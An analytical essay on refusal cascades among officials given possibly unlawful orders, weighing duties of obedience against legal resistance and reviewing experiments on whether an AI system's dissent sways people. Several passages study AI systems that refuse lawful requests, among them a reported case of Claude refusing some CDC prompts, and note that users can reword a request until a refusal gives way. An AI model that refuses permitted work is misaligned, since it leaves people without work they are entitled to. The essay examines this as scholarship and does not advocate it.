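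Having the best lawyer decide first can make matters worse. If Ann's readings were right 71 per cent of the time, Bob and everyone after him would defer to her whatever they had read, and the office would be wrong 29 per cent of the time. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, and some courts, including the U.S. Navy's, still use a similar order. If Ann and Bob are equally accurate, Bob can also help by following his own reading when it conflicts with Ann's, instead of tossing a coin. He is no less likely to be right, and Carol can then infer both readings exactly, which cuts the share of wrong cascades to about 16 per cent.

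In a real office, a lawyer who can't decide will usually comply, because refusing is riskier. If every lawyer does this, the whole office will comply once Ann does. Bob complies whatever he has read, so Carol learns nothing from his choice and also complies whatever she has read. Cascades still go wrong about a quarter of the time overall, but more of the mistakes are now wrongful compliance. The later lawyers would all refuse about 11 per cent of lawful orders and comply with about 38 per cent of unlawful ones. Something similar happened at the FBI, whose general counsel gave the NSA's surveillance programme little thought because the Justice Department had already found it lawful.

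These figures assume that every lawyer's evidence is weak. In Banerjee's model, people choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which is right, and can still settle on a wrong one. But wrong cascades do not form if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, according to *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017). A lawyer who finds a Supreme Court decision directly on point will follow it even if forty colleagues have done the opposite.

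The figures also assume that the lawyers err independently, which is less realistic. Israeli officials, for example, were divided over the legal overhaul. *Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* connects such divisions to motivated reasoning, in which people accept arguments that suit their party and look for faults in the rest. Nine lawyers with the same politics may misread an order in the same way, as identical copies of an AI model might. Even their written readings could then produce a wrong majority far more often than the table suggests.

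### Hidden objections and borrowed ones

In the refusal cascades Kuran's theory describes, the later refusers had objected all along and were waiting for others to refuse. In an informational cascade, the later refusers object because their colleagues' choices have changed their minds. In both cases, an observer outside the office would see one official after another refusing.

A secret ballot can distinguish the two only if somebody holds it before the first refusal. If the general counsel polled Carol afterwards, she would honestly answer that the order was probably unlawful, though she would have answered differently an hour earlier. The general counsel would find no falsification because her private and public preferences would match. The table lists evidence that would help an observer.

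| What happens | If later refusers already objected | If they relied on colleagues' choices |
|---|---|---|
| The observer finds notes written before anyone refused | Their notes call the order unlawful | Some of their notes call it lawful |
| An independent lawyer publicly finds the order lawful | Most go on refusing | Many go back to work |
| The first refuser admits that she misread the file | Most go on refusing | Many reconsider |
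| The punishment for refusing becomes milder | More people refuse | Little changes |

The independent lawyer's opinion has a large effect because an informational cascade rests on little evidence. If her opinions, too, are right 70 per cent of the time, the next lawyer who had privately read the order as lawful would, after hearing from her, put the chance that it was unlawful at about 36 per cent and comply. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such cascades fragile, and say that a small piece of news is much less likely to change behaviour that people keep up for fear of punishment or disapproval, as in Kuran's models.

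When an official explains her refusal, colleagues can also check her argument instead of relying on how many others have refused. Hagan Scotten, one of the prosecutors on the Adams case, wrote that he agreed with Danielle Sassoon's refusal for the reasons stated in her letter to the attorney general. He knew the evidence and could have said which of her reasons he thought were wrong, so his resignation seems much more likely to reflect a view he already held than one he borrowed. Lawyers elsewhere in the department who had read only the headlines would have had to rely more on the reputations of those who resigned.

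### The case for obeying elected leaders

Even if officials refused sincerely and were right about the facts, they may not have been entitled to refuse. The argument that they were not starts from the fact that voters can remove a president but not a civil servant. *Tales From the Swamp*, an America First Policy Institute report based on interviews with former Trump appointees, says that career staff delayed, leaked and refused to carry out policies, and concludes that they should not obstruct lawful policies that elected officials support. Bove (2025), in *Letter from Acting Deputy Attorney General Emil Bove III to U.S. Attorney*, made the same argument to Sassoon after she refused to drop the Adams case. He called the president "the only elected official in the Executive Branch", although the vice president is also elected.

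Another argument is that officials owe obedience whether or not they agree with the policy. Bove's example was Viktor Bout, an arms dealer whom President Biden released from prison in 2022. Bove thought the decision questionable, but a prosecutor from Sassoon's office had filed a motion to help carry it out. "That was your job here," he told Sassoon. He added that local officials lack the information to question their superiors' judgements. A prosecutor in Manhattan may indeed not know about a diplomatic negotiation or a threat to national security.

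Another argument against resistance is that it makes it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible. Heo and Wirsching (2025), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency*, model a government whose voters judge a reform by the quality of public services, which officials who dislike the reform can secretly spoil. Voters know this may be happening but can't tell when, so they learn less about the reform from bad services. Some politicians then avoid good reforms for fear of being blamed, while others introduce bad ones because they can blame the staff. One of the cases that prompted the model was in New York, where sanitation workers left rubbish uncollected for more than a week around the time of a vaccine mandate in 2021. The argument is strong against working slowly but much weaker against open refusal, because voters can see who did what.

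If these premises are right, an official should carry out a lawful order or resign. On this view, collective refusal is harder to defend than individual refusal, because one official can seldom stop an order, but if refusal spreads to everyone, unelected staff have a veto. Federal employees also have no right to strike, and an office that agreed to stop work on a lawful order might in effect be striking.

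Bove's argument was incomplete, however, because he and Sassoon disagreed about whether the order was proper. He wrote that she had no discretion to interpret the Constitution "in a manner inconsistent with the policies" of the president and the attorney general. Taken literally, this would prevent an official from ever refusing on constitutional grounds, but his premises about elections do not require a rule that broad. He also quoted a memorandum in which the attorney general threatened to discipline lawyers who refused to advance "good-faith arguments" or declined to sign briefs because of their personal political views. But Sassoon objected that she could not make the arguments in good faith.

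He had a stronger case on the department's power to drop charges. He cited decisions suggesting that a judge can refuse a prosecutor's motion to dismiss only in narrow circumstances, perhaps only for bad faith. The judge in the Adams case did end the prosecution.

### The case for putting the law first

Defenders of refusal reply that statutes also express the voters' will, because elected legislators pass the laws that create agencies and set their duties. Ingber (2018), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State*, argues that officials' authority to resist comes from politically accountable sources, including Congress and earlier presidential decisions. She thinks people who fear a "deep state" overlook this. But she also criticizes those who regard officials as the republic's last safeguard, because Congress and the courts may become complacent if they expect civil servants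 to restrain the president.

An official can also defeat the voters' choice by obeying. *Administrative Sabotage*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes agencies that try to destroy the programmes they administer. They do this at the request of presidents, because repealing a statute is difficult and politically risky. If the agency's grants really are mandatory, the nine lawyers who help to withhold them are undoing a decision of Congress, and their refusal would protect it.

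This argument justifies refusal only if someone can tell which orders are illegal, and officials may judge that badly. Nou's *Civil Servant Disobedience* compares an official who openly defies an order to a citizen who commits civil disobedience, and looks for conditions that would justify the defiance. According to Michael Herz's review on the legal website Jotwell, political appointees must have stopped listening to their career staff, and the order must clearly violate legality or another important value. The official must have tried every internal remedy that has a chance of working, keep to matters she is qualified to judge, and accept the legal consequences. Nou suggests that these conditions together may make disobedience hard to justify in most real cases.

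Sassoon met several of the conditions for a legitimate refusal. She appealed to the attorney general, stayed within a prosecutor's ordinary duties and resigned. But Bove maintained that the department had listened to her, since he had met with her three times, twice with her team, and invited written submissions. The attorney general did not grant the meeting Sassoon had requested. Sassoon and Bove disagreed about whether the order clearly violated anything.

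Herz has doubts about the conditions themselves. He would also ask how important the violated value is and whether the disobedience is proportionate to the violation, and he wonders whether an official sometimes has a duty to disobey. Another difficulty arises when refusals spread, because each person who joins would have to meet the conditions herself. Ann may have read the statute carefully and tried every remedy, but Carol, who refused because Ann and Bob did, has no firm conviction of her own and no record of trying to be heard.

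Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, has studied officials who work against their superiors' wishes, usually in secret, which she calls guerrilla government. One of her cases is Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese diplomat in Lithuania who saved Jewish refugees by issuing thousands of visas without permission. Other officials slowed permits out of spite. She found that the people she studied served their own ideas of the public interest, a finding that critics of resistance could cite. But she advises managers to listen to their staff, because secret resistance grows when staff have few ways to object openly. Of 216 experienced managers she surveyed, 213 said well-managed dissent was essential to a healthy organisation. They were endorsing argument before a decision, and might not have endorsed refusal after it.

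### Three orders

Suppose a new government decides to close a regional office that its staff think does excellent work, and has the legal power to do so. Both sides of the dispute would tell the staff to object and then either do the work or leave, even if a secret ballot showed that 95 per cent of them opposed the closure. A hidden majority among citizens matters because citizens are entitled to choose their government, but an agency's staff are not entitled to choose its policy. Nou leaves some room for refusing a lawful order that is morally repugnant, but a badly judged closure would hardly qualify. In one of Ingber's examples, obstacles inside the executive branch hindered President Obama's effort to close the Guantánamo prison. People who think such resistance is legitimate against one president would have to accept it against another.

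Suppose the head of an agency tells a clerk to shred files that a court has ordered the agency to keep. The clerk and anyone else the head asks should refuse. The America First Policy Institute defends only lawful policies, so its argument does not apply. *Civil Servant Suits*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, finds a right to resist unlawful orders in both statutes and common law, though officials rarely use it and few understand it. A spreading refusal is also least likely to be mistaken in a case like this, because almost everybody can read a court order correctly. If the clerk's colleagues keep quiet, they are probably afraid, and an open refusal could encourage them without misleading anybody.

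Orders are hardest to judge when competent lawyers disagree about them, as they might about the grants if the clause that persuaded one of the nine really were ambiguous. If each lawyer's reading is right only 55 per cent of the time, a cascade will be wrong about 43 per cent of the time, whether it leads to refusal or compliance. Officials also rely more on one another's judgement when they are unsure, which is when their agreement is the weakest evidence that they are right. Under Nou's standard, the lawyers have no case for disobeying, because the violation is not clear. A lawyer who thinks the memorandum's argument is false still has good reason not to sign it, but she can ask the general counsel to give the work to somebody else. Organising the office so that nobody will do the work is much harder to justify.

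An official could also ask a court whether a policy is lawful. *Civil Servant Suits* defends lawsuits like the one immigration agents brought in 2012 against President Obama's policy of deferring deportation for people who had come to the country as children. The courts dismissed that case without deciding whether the policy was lawful. Allowing such suits might require judges to review every executive order that needs civil servants' help, but *Civil Servant Suits* treats this danger as overstated.

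A court may take months, however, and the right to pay the grants may lapse at the end of this month. If the lawyers refuse wrongly, the government loses a few days, but if they comply wrongly, the recipients may lose the money for good. Herz's test of proportion would favour delay. Bove would presumably answer that weighing those risks is the job of the people voters chose. The general counsel could at least find out how doubtful the order is by asking all nine lawyers to write down their reading of it before the meeting. If they split five to four, none of them could claim that the order was clearly unlawful. If all nine called it unlawful, he could not tell the head of the agency that the objection came from one stubborn lawyer.

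## Whether people treat an AI system's dissent as a colleague's

Suppose the general counsel asks an AI system, instead of a lawyer, to draft the grants memorandum. In front of all nine lawyers, the system declines and explains that the statute requires the agency to pay. Six of them privately agree. Whether any of them then refuses to write the memorandum depends partly on whether they treat the system's refusal as they would a colleague's.

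A colleague who refuses can help a wavering official in three ways. His refusal is evidence that the order is wrong. It gives her company, so she no longer feels alone. It may also lower the punishment she expects, because her superior now has two people to deal with, or because she sees that the first refuser came to no harm. The two colleagues who refused in Milgram's experiment may have helped his subjects in all these ways. An AI system might provide evidence but little company, and it could make refusing more dangerous.

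The payoffs from the ten-lawyer office show why the difference matters. A lawyer whose private preference for opposing the order is 0.6 refuses once four colleagues have. Suppose three have refused, and then the AI system refuses too. If she counts the system as a colleague, she joins them. If she counts it as half a colleague, she keeps working. But if its explanation raises her private preference to 0.7, her threshold falls to three, and she refuses even if she doesn't count the system as a colleague at all. Suppose its refusal also leaves the lawyers as the only ones who can write the memorandum, so the general counsel punishes refusal more harshly. If this makes refusing worth two points less to her, her threshold goes back up to four and she keeps working.

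### Reasons and bare answers

Much of the research on AI and conformity asks whether people will follow an AI, which bears mainly on whether they treat its answers as evidence. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. People in another group each joined a video call with six others, who were secretly working for the researchers. In 12 of the dilemmas, all six gave an answer that most people would reject. The other two groups heard a robotic voice give similarly unpopular answers. They believed it was an autonomous AI system, but a researcher was playing recordings. For one of these groups, the voice added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In the three groups that heard unpopular answers, people said their own answers aloud and then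 entered them on a private form.

The voice that gave reasons moved people's answers about as much as the six human callers did, while the voice that gave only answers moved them much less. But the human callers influenced people differently from the voice that gave reasons. On the video call with the human callers, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent when the voice gave reasons and 0.8 per cent when it gave only answers.

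People on the call often said one thing and wrote another, falsifying their preferences in front of six strangers who had no power over them. Those who heard the AI voice had little reason to hide anything from it. In interviews afterwards, one person on the call mentioned a fear of judgement and "some kind of social punishment". Someone who had heard the voice give no reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

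The 0.8 per cent figure probably reflects people who ignored the voice and gave their own opinion twice. The 2.6 per cent is more interesting, because those people seem to have changed their minds. But the experiment compares one machine that gives arguments with six callers who give only answers, so it can't show whether people would find an AI's reasoning as persuasive as a colleague's.

Venerina and colleagues' measure of conformity also has a problem. They describe their index as the distance between a person's answers and those of the control group, and they read a short distance as strong conformity. But nobody had influenced the control group, so a short distance should mean that people resisted. If so, the voice that gave no reasons would have had the most influence. The interviews make this unlikely, since people who heard that voice called it a soulless machine or thought it undertrained,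 while those who heard the reasons credited it with knowing moral rules. The researchers probably described the index wrongly, but the size of the shift is uncertain until someone checks the data. The gap between spoken and written answers doesn't depend on the index.

If the finding holds for legal questions, the system's explanation of the statute might persuade an unsure lawyer, who would then say what she thought. A refusal that was only a one-sentence apology would probably have much less effect.

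An AI system's refusal is weaker evidence that an order is unlawful if the system often refuses lawful orders too. Suppose a lawyer thinks an order is equally likely to be lawful or unlawful, and knows that the system refuses 80 per cent of unlawful orders and 10 per cent of lawful ones. If it refuses this order, she should put the chance that the order is unlawful at about 89 per cent. If the system instead refuses 40 per cent of lawful orders, that chance is only about 67 per cent. Officials who have watched a system turn down harmless requests therefore have good reason to give less weight to its refusal of a harmful one. A human colleague can gain credibility by risking her job, as the prosecutors who resigned in Manhattan did, but an AI system has no salary or pension to lose, so its credibility has to come from its record and its arguments.

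### One dissenting AI among several

People also treat agreement among AI systems as evidence, and a dissenting system weakens the effect of that agreement. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and had each make 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. The participants guessed first, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was right 70 per cent of the time, while the participants' first guesses were right about 64 per cent of the time.

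The table shows how often people dropped a first guess that differed from the majority of the advisers.

| How the advisers split | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Much of this pattern is sensible. If the advisers' errors were independent, the odds that a unanimous panel of three was right would be almost 13 to 1, while the odds that a two-to-one majority was right would be only about 2 to 1. A person who trusts her own guess nearly as much as a single adviser's has little reason to give way to a two-to-one majority.

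With independent advisers, a four-to-one split is as strong as a unanimous three, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the others. Yet in all three tasks, people held on to their own guesses more often against four advisers out of five than against three out of three. A dissenter may therefore help people stand by their own judgement more than the evidence it provides would justify, as Asch's dissenters seemed to do even when they were wrong. This result is only suggestive, because different people saw the panels of three and five, each group had only about 30 people, and the advisers had learned from the same data, so their errors were not independent. The researchers also did not assign the splits at random, and the advisers presumably disagreed more often about harder cases, on which people may behave differently anyway.

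Tsuchiya and Baba's participants felt little pressure to agree with the AI advisers, rating it between 1 and 1.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 6. Giving three advisers names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone made no clear difference to how often people followed them. Several participants said they had treated the advisers' opinions as votes, though a few said they felt pressured by repeated opinions. Giving an agency's drafting system a name and a face would probably not make officials treat it as a colleague.

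Earlier experiments with robots gave broadly similar results. Tsuchiya and Baba review studies in which people conformed less to robots and virtual characters than to humans on simple visual tasks. When the task was uncertain, such as judging someone's emotions, robots had more influence as sources of information. Robots that looked or behaved more like humans could also exert more social pressure, though usually less than people do. Results for simple tasks vary, though. Venerina and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which robots induced conformity almost as often as human helpers did. The lawyers' question about the statute is closer to the uncertain tasks, so a system's opinion might well influence them. But the lawyers face a human majority, and these experiments did not test whether an AI adviser or a robot helps people resist one.

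### An AI that argues with the seniors

To test that, researchers need an AI that disagrees with a group while someone in the group privately shares the AI's doubts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They divided 96 Koreans into 24 groups and randomly made three members of each group seniors and one a junior. Each group held two 20-minute text chats, one to discuss whom to promote and the other to discuss which contractor to hire. The researchers gave the seniors background information that favoured a safe choice, and gave the junior information that favoured a bold one. They also told everyone that the seniors would judge the junior's contribution and could award or withhold part of the junior's pay.

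Every group held one of its two discussions without an AI. In the other, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, posted a polite objection to the emerging consensus about every eight messages. In half of the groups, the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as if they were its own opinions. The chat labelled these posts as coming from the AI, and only the junior knew about the private channel.

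| Juniors' average ratings, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI objects | AI objects and relays the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the AI only objected, the juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised, but they felt no safer and did not speak up more. They wrote about 535 characters on average, compared with 578 without the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seniors' feelings hardly changed. Across all the discussions, about 80 per cent of decisions followed the seniors' preference.

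*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier pilot with 12 groups, in which the AI's objections raised satisfaction among both juniors and seniors. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." The juniors' sense of safety rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but with only 12 juniors this could easily be chance. The pilot is probably not separate evidence from the 2026 study, because the juniors' average safety rating with the AI and the spread of their ratings are identical in the two papers. The 12 groups are most likely the ones in the 2026 study where the AI only objected.

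Juniors felt less like outsiders when the AI in the chat questioned the seniors, which suggests that an AI's dissent provides some company. But they were no more willing to act on the feeling, and it may have been weaker than the comfort of a human ally. The researchers decided against adding a second junior for comparison because this would have changed the three-against-one balance they wanted to study. The experiment therefore can't show how the AI's support compares with a human colleague's.

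The researchers had designed the AI to argue against whatever the group was coming to agree on, and some seniors noticed that it changed its position when the group did. An adviser that objects to every consensus provides no evidence about any of them, because it would object as often to lawful orders as to unlawful ones. One senior reported having "just kind of ignored it" because it was an AI, and another said its words carried less weight because it was not a person. A senior in the pilot found it a useful prompt at first but paid it less attention as the discussion went on.

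A dissenter whom the majority ignores can still help someone else in the room, as the partner with poor eyesight did in Allen and Levine's experiment. But the subjects in that experiment only had to state what they saw, whereas the juniors in Lee and colleagues' study had to persuade three people who held power over them. One junior thought the AI had not changed the seniors' opinions or relieved the pressure on juniors, and would rather have decided without it.

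### Speaking through the AI

The private channel was meant to protect juniors by letting them disagree without anybody knowing. Because the AI also raised objections of its own, the seniors could not tell which ones had come from the junior. Juniors' safety scores fell by more than a point, although Lee and colleagues had expected them to rise. If the pilot groups are the same ones, the fall was larger than the table shows, because the other 12 juniors must have averaged about 4.8 without the AI, compared with 3.17 when they could speak through it.

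The interviews suggest why. Juniors watched the seniors pass over AI messages that contained the juniors' opinions, though the seniors did not know this. One had hoped their view would get more recognition if it came from the AI, and felt "a little intimidated" when it did not. Others disliked waiting for the AI's next turn or thought it made their point too formally. Someone asked who would be responsible if a message changed the decision, the person who had the idea or the system that posted it. Juniors with the private channel wrote more, about 709 characters on average, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons the researchers made.

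When a channel presents people's objections as a machine's, others cannot learn that a colleague objects. The seniors saw only that a machine disagreed with them, as it always did. Suppose each of the six lawyers with doubts entered her objection in the agency's drafting system, and the system posted six well-argued paragraphs under its own name. The general counsel might learn that the legal argument was weak, but the lawyers would learn no more about one another than if each had sent him a private memo. An anonymous signature on a staff declaration at least reveals that some employee objects.

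Despite the AI's objections, the seniors still controlled the junior's bonus, and the AI could neither stop them from withholding it nor share the loss. An AI's dissent could lower the expected punishment in other ways. A lawyer might say that she had relied on the system's reading of the statute, and her superior might find it harder to call her view eccentric or partisan. She might also expect him to blame the system's developer, but he could equally blame her for choosing the system or for asking it a leading question. If the system refuses to draft a memorandum, he may demand that she write it herself. Lee and colleagues' design included none of these possibilities.

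An onlooker also learns little about her own risk from what happens to an AI system that refuses. Milgram's subjects could judge their risk by what happened to two people in the same position. But if the general counsel tolerates the system's refusal, a lawyer can't infer that he would tolerate hers. If he angrily replaces it with another product, she may learn something about his temper, but she will know that he can't dismiss software for insubordination as he can dismiss her.

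### When the AI is one of many

Seniors in the Korean groups discounted what the AI wrote because they knew it was an AI. A larger experiment suggests that people's reluctance to follow an AI can weaken when there are many AIs. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up groups of 24 players, of whom 0 to 18 were language models. In each of 40 rounds, randomly and anonymously paired players described the same abstract shape, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The groups gradually settled on shared ways of describing the shape.

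Afterwards, the human players reviewed nine of their exchanges, judging whether each partner had been a person or an AI and rating how willing they were to adopt the partner's description. In groups with up to 12 agents, they were less willing if they thought the partner was an AI. In groups with 18 agents, this gap disappeared and may have reversed. People more readily adopted descriptions that resembled what the rest of the group was writing, and in the 18-agent groups most of the other members were agents. People in these groups also agreed less with the final description than people in groups with three agents did. Some of them seem to have gone along with wording they did not much like.

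The players rated their willingness after the game, and the researchers did not tell them who had been an AI. Some players may have decided that a description was by an AI because they disliked it, in which case their reluctance would have caused the label. The reversal also rests on very few people, since a group with 18 agents has only six humans. Nobody gave orders in the game, and the players had no convictions to hide about how to describe a shape. Their adjustment resembles the switch to a new name in Centola and colleagues' experiment more than an official's decision to refuse.

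Still, the experiment suggests two things about how an AI's dissent might work in an office. If AI systems came to do most of the drafting and checking, officials might stop discounting what they write, and the systems' compliance could then influence people as much as their dissent. Consistency also seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues told the agents in groups with eight agents to stick to their own descriptions, the groups reached weaker agreement, but the agents' influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, relative to their influence over the words, more than doubled. A weaker language model, which could not keep its descriptions steady from round to round, had less influence than the original. An AI that states one objection and maintains it might therefore affect people more than the one in the Korean groups, which objected to whatever the groups seemed to want.

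### An AI that refuses an order

The experiments differ in the majority that people faced and in what the AI did.

| Experiment | Majority that people faced | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Venerina and colleagues | Six people on a call, or no majority but a single AI voice | Gave answers that most people reject, with or without reasons |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Up to five AI advisers | Joined the other advisers or dissented from them |
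| Chen and colleagues | A mixture of people and AI agents | Proposed descriptions, as the human players did |
| Lee and colleagues | Three human seniors | Objected to the seniors' view, sometimes in the junior's place |

Venerina, Tsuchiya and Chen and their colleagues test whether people conform to AI systems. Only Lee and colleagues test an AI that dissents from a human majority, and their AI had no order to refuse. It offered arguments in a discussion, and the group could reach its decision without the AI. None of these experiments shows whether an AI system's refusal makes people less likely to obey the same order.

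The closest evidence comes from a 2014 study by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, in which people told a small humanoid robot to knock down a tower that it claimed to have built. When the robot protested and acted distressed, people were less likely to make it finish and less comfortable giving the order. But because they were giving the robot orders, its refusal affected them as a subordinate's might affect a boss, not as it might affect the subordinate's colleagues. Pity for the robot could also explain the result, and an office drafting system that politely declines a task is unlikely to inspire much pity.

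People can think that an order is wrong and still comply, as many of Milgram's obedient subjects did, so the separate findings don't establish that an AI with good reasons would start a refusal cascade by persuading officials and keeping them company. The juniors in Korea already disagreed with the seniors, and the AI's support made them more satisfied without making them feel safer or write more. If fear of punishment keeps an official quiet, giving her more reasons to object may do little more than make her compliance more uncomfortable.

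The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A manager in a simulated office could order participants to do something that would unfairly cost another person money, and threaten to cut the pay of anyone who refused. One group would receive only the order. A second would also read the case against it on an unsigned sheet of paper. A third would see an AI system refuse and give the same case, and a fourth would see a human colleague do so. If more people refused after reading the sheet than after receiving the order alone, the case itself would have caused the difference. If the AI's refusal led still more people to refuse, the additional effect might come from having someone else refuse with them. Comparing the third and fourth groups would then show how close the AI's effect came to a human colleague's.

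The researchers would also have to ask the participants in private, before anyone refused, whether they objected to the order. Otherwise they could not tell people the AI had persuaded from people who had objected all along. To learn whether the AI's refusal made disobedience seem safer, they could ask how much pay each participant expected to lose by refusing. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in obedience from 65 to 50 per cent, they would need about 170 participants in each condition, compared with the 12 juniors in each half of Lee and colleagues' experiment.

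## Refusals seen by one person, and refusals repeated by every copy

Nobody has run that experiment, so the case for expecting an AI system's refusal to set off refusals among officials rests on an argument with four premises.

1. The staff learn that the system has refused.
2. They take its refusal as a judgement on the order.
3. They count the system as company, so an official who is waiting for others to refuse has one fewer to wait for.
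4. Enough of them have thresholds low enough that this company brings out one person, whose refusal brings out another, and so on.

If the staff never hear of the AI's refusal, or blame it on a software fault, it has no effect. If they take it seriously but feel no less alone, it can still influence them by persuading them that the order is wrong. Even if everyone counts the AI as a colleague, its refusal can't start a chain of refusals in an office where the next person will refuse only after five others have. The strength of the argument also depends on whether the refusal comes from one AI instance on one person's screen or from every copy of a model that a whole government uses.

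### A refusal on one screen

In the earlier example, all nine lawyers were in the room when the system declined to draft the grants memorandum. Officials will more often be alone with such a system. Suppose one of the six doubters asks it for a draft at her desk on Wednesday night, and the instance declines and cites the statute. Her colleagues don't know this happened. If she mentions it to one of them at lunch, two people know, and neither can tell who else has heard. She is no better able to coordinate with the other five than Helen was after the friend's first whisper.

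She can also reword the request and ask again. If the system refuses seven out of ten wordings, the chance that it refuses five different ones is only about 17 per cent. Once one works, the earlier refusals look like a glitch, and the memorandum that reaches the general counsel doesn't mention them. A human colleague who refused and then agreed the next day would at least have to explain why he changed his mind.

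Officials have already encountered refusals like this and treated them as faults. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The episode appears in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's decision in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work, and told the Pentagon that the problem was "almost resolved". The judge found nothing to suggest that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent.

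The CDC was probably right that the product was set up for the wrong users, but experiences like this may teach officials to work around a refusal even when the order is unlawful.

The instance also loses nothing visible by refusing. Its session ends whether it complies or refuses, and the next person to open the program finds it unchanged. If anyone loses something by the refusal, it is the company that made the system, and an official at her desk has no reason to think of that.

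Secrecy makes these problems worse. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores or what the Pentagon asks. If an instance refused an order inside a classified system, the user would know, and so would anyone in the department who read the logs. Senior officials would decide whether anyone else heard about it. An agency could post every refusal where all the staff can read it, which would make a refusal about as public as an objection at a meeting, but a general counsel who wanted a memorandum written quickly would be unlikely to choose that.

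### Ten copies are not ten colleagues

Identical copies of an AI system can partly make up for this. Suppose the minister's order requires Helen and Martin each to use the ministry's AI system, and each knows that the other has to use it too. If the system refuses such an order 99 times in 100, then when it refuses Helen, she can be almost certain that it has refused Martin as well. They are then like two people whom a mediator has emailed separately, and they could refuse together if both intended to treat the system's refusal as their signal. But Helen has learned only how the system behaves, not whether Martin objects or would treat its refusal as a signal.

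Many copies provide much less evidence than the same number of independent people. Suppose each copy estimates how likely an order is to be unlawful, and each estimate has an error with variance v. If the errors are independent, the average of n estimates has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent estimates would have variance v/m, so the n copies are worth

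m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. When r is 0 they are worth n, and when r is 1 they are worth one.

| Correlation between the copies' errors | What 10 copies are worth | What 1,000 copies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

However many copies there are, their refusals can't count as more than 1/r independent refusals, where r is the correlation between copies. Copies that read the same file will have a correlation close to 1. The correlation will be lower if each copy reads a different region's file, because each then has some facts of its own. Models from different companies probably fall in between, since they learn from much of the same text.

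Staff learn even less from a refusal they expected. Suppose they know that the system refuses 98 per cent of unlawful orders about withholding public money and 90 per cent of lawful ones. An official who thought an order equally likely to be lawful or unlawful should put the chance that it is unlawful at 52 per cent if the system refuses and 17 per cent if it complies, so she would learn far more from compliance. A superior who knows what the system usually refuses can also give the work to someone else before the staff have seen any refusal.

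If copies of an AI system err alike, a mistake by one is repeated by all of them. Suppose 20 regional offices must decide whether a new rule lets them pay a certain kind of grant, and any reader, human or AI, has a one in ten chance of misreading the rule. With 20 lawyers who err independently, about two offices will get it wrong, and head office may notice because the other 18 disagree. With 20 copies that err alike, there is a one in ten chance that every office gets it wrong. If the mistake is to refuse, lawful payments stop across the country in the same week. The safeguard of collecting nine written readings also fails, because nine such copies are wrong as often as one.

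Copies that can read one another's answers may also follow one another. Soffer and colleagues gave 12 open-weight models questions with one right answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong one. When the peers had the model's own group label, the models switched to the wrong answer 16.7 per cent of the time. When an ally from that group gave the correct answer, they still switched 16.4 per cent of the time, whereas Asch's human subjects made far fewer errors when they had a truthful partner. Telling the models to reason before answering helped much more, cutting their conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. The result is only suggestive because the models were answering factual questions, not responding to orders, but it gives no reason to expect one dissenting copy to bring out the others.

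### Replacing the second, third and fourth people to refuse

In the ten-lawyer office, with thresholds from 0 to 9, one refusal led all ten to refuse. Suppose the agency replaces the lawyers with thresholds 1, 2 and 3 with three copies of an AI system. Seven lawyers remain, with thresholds of 0 and 4 through 9. The lawyer with threshold 0 still refuses on Monday. Whether the other six follow depends on what the copies do and on how those lawyers count them.

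| What the three copies do | How the lawyers count them | Refusals among the seven lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | It makes no difference | 1 |
| Refuse | As software, which doesn't count | 1 |
| Refuse | As one colleague between them | 1 |
| Refuse | As half a colleague each | 1 |
| Refuse | As a full colleague each | 7 |

The lawyer with threshold 4 needs to see four colleagues refusing. She sees one colleague and three copies refusing, so she has to count each copy as a full colleague. If she refused anyway, the lawyer with threshold 5 would see two people refusing and would still need the copies to count for three, and the same holds for everyone after that. If the lawyers treat identical copies as the formula does, as one reader who has answered three times, the chain never restarts.

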